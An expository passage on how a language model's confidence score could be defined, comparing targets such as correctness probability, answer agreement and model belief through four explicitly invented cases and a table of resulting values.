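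Chen and colleagues suggest two tests that work with signals on any scale. In the first, the tester uses the signal to flag doubtful answers, allows false alarms on fewer than one right answer in 1,000, and measures the share of wrong answers flagged. The second uses conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of candidate answers and guarantees that the set contains a right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. A signal that ranks repeated mistakes above right answers needs larger sets to meet the guarantee. Both tests would reveal where using agreement as the signal rewards repeated mistakes. Both also require verdicts on which answers are right, so someone who cares only about measuring belief can reject them.

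### Four cases that separate the targets

The remaining way to argue for a target is to take cases where the targets differ and ask which number seems right. All the details in the cases below are invented.

- **A repeated mistake.** The model gives the same wrong answer in 95% of its runs and is 95% sure of it. Of all the answers that resemble this one, 30% are right.
- **Several right answers.** The model knows four suitable drugs, is certain of each, and picks one at random.
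- **A half-right answer.** The model always gives the same two claims, equally important, one true and one false. It is 80% sure that both are true. Similar answers are always half right too.
- **A split among experts.** Sixty of 100 experts accept an explanation, and their grades for it average 0.65. The model gives it in 80% of its runs and is 70% sure of it.

| Confidence should equal | Repeated mistake | Several right answers | Half-right answer | Split among experts |
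|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of a correct answer | 0.30 | 1 | 0 if strict, 1 if one true claim is enough | 0.60 for a random expert, 1 for the majority |
| Agreement among answers | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.80 |
| The quality of the answer | 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| What the model believes | 0.95 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| What serves the reader's decision | 0.30 | 1 | 0 or 1, depending on the claim the reader needs | The chance that it meets the reader's standard |

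If confidence is supposed to warn people about errors, the repeated mistake counts against both agreement and belief as confidence targets. Someone who instead wants confidence to be an honest report will reject that premise.

When a question has several right answers, most people feel that having many good options is no reason for doubt. Of the proposed targets, only agreement conflicts with this intuition. Anyone who took the question to be asking for the single best drug would not share the intuition. Liang and colleagues offer a way to keep both reactions by defining uncertainty as how widely the model's possible outputs are spread and confidence as its belief that the answer is correct. Under these definitions, the model can be uncertain which answer to give and still be confident that the one it gives is correct.

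People who think partial truth is worth something would set the confidence target for a half-right answer at 0.50. A programmer whose code fails because of one wrong line would insist on 0. Others would refuse to give the whole answer a single number and would give one to each claim instead.

Using the share of experts who accept an answer as the confidence target relies on the intuition that a reader deserves to know about the disagreement. If 60% of experts accept the answer, this intuition favours a target of 0.60 over the 1 that a majority vote would give. Someone who thinks the question has a definite answer will object that the share measures only opinion. That objection is persuasive when the question is what year a bridge opened, but much less so when it is whether an explanation of the bridge's collapse gives enough weight to poor maintenance.
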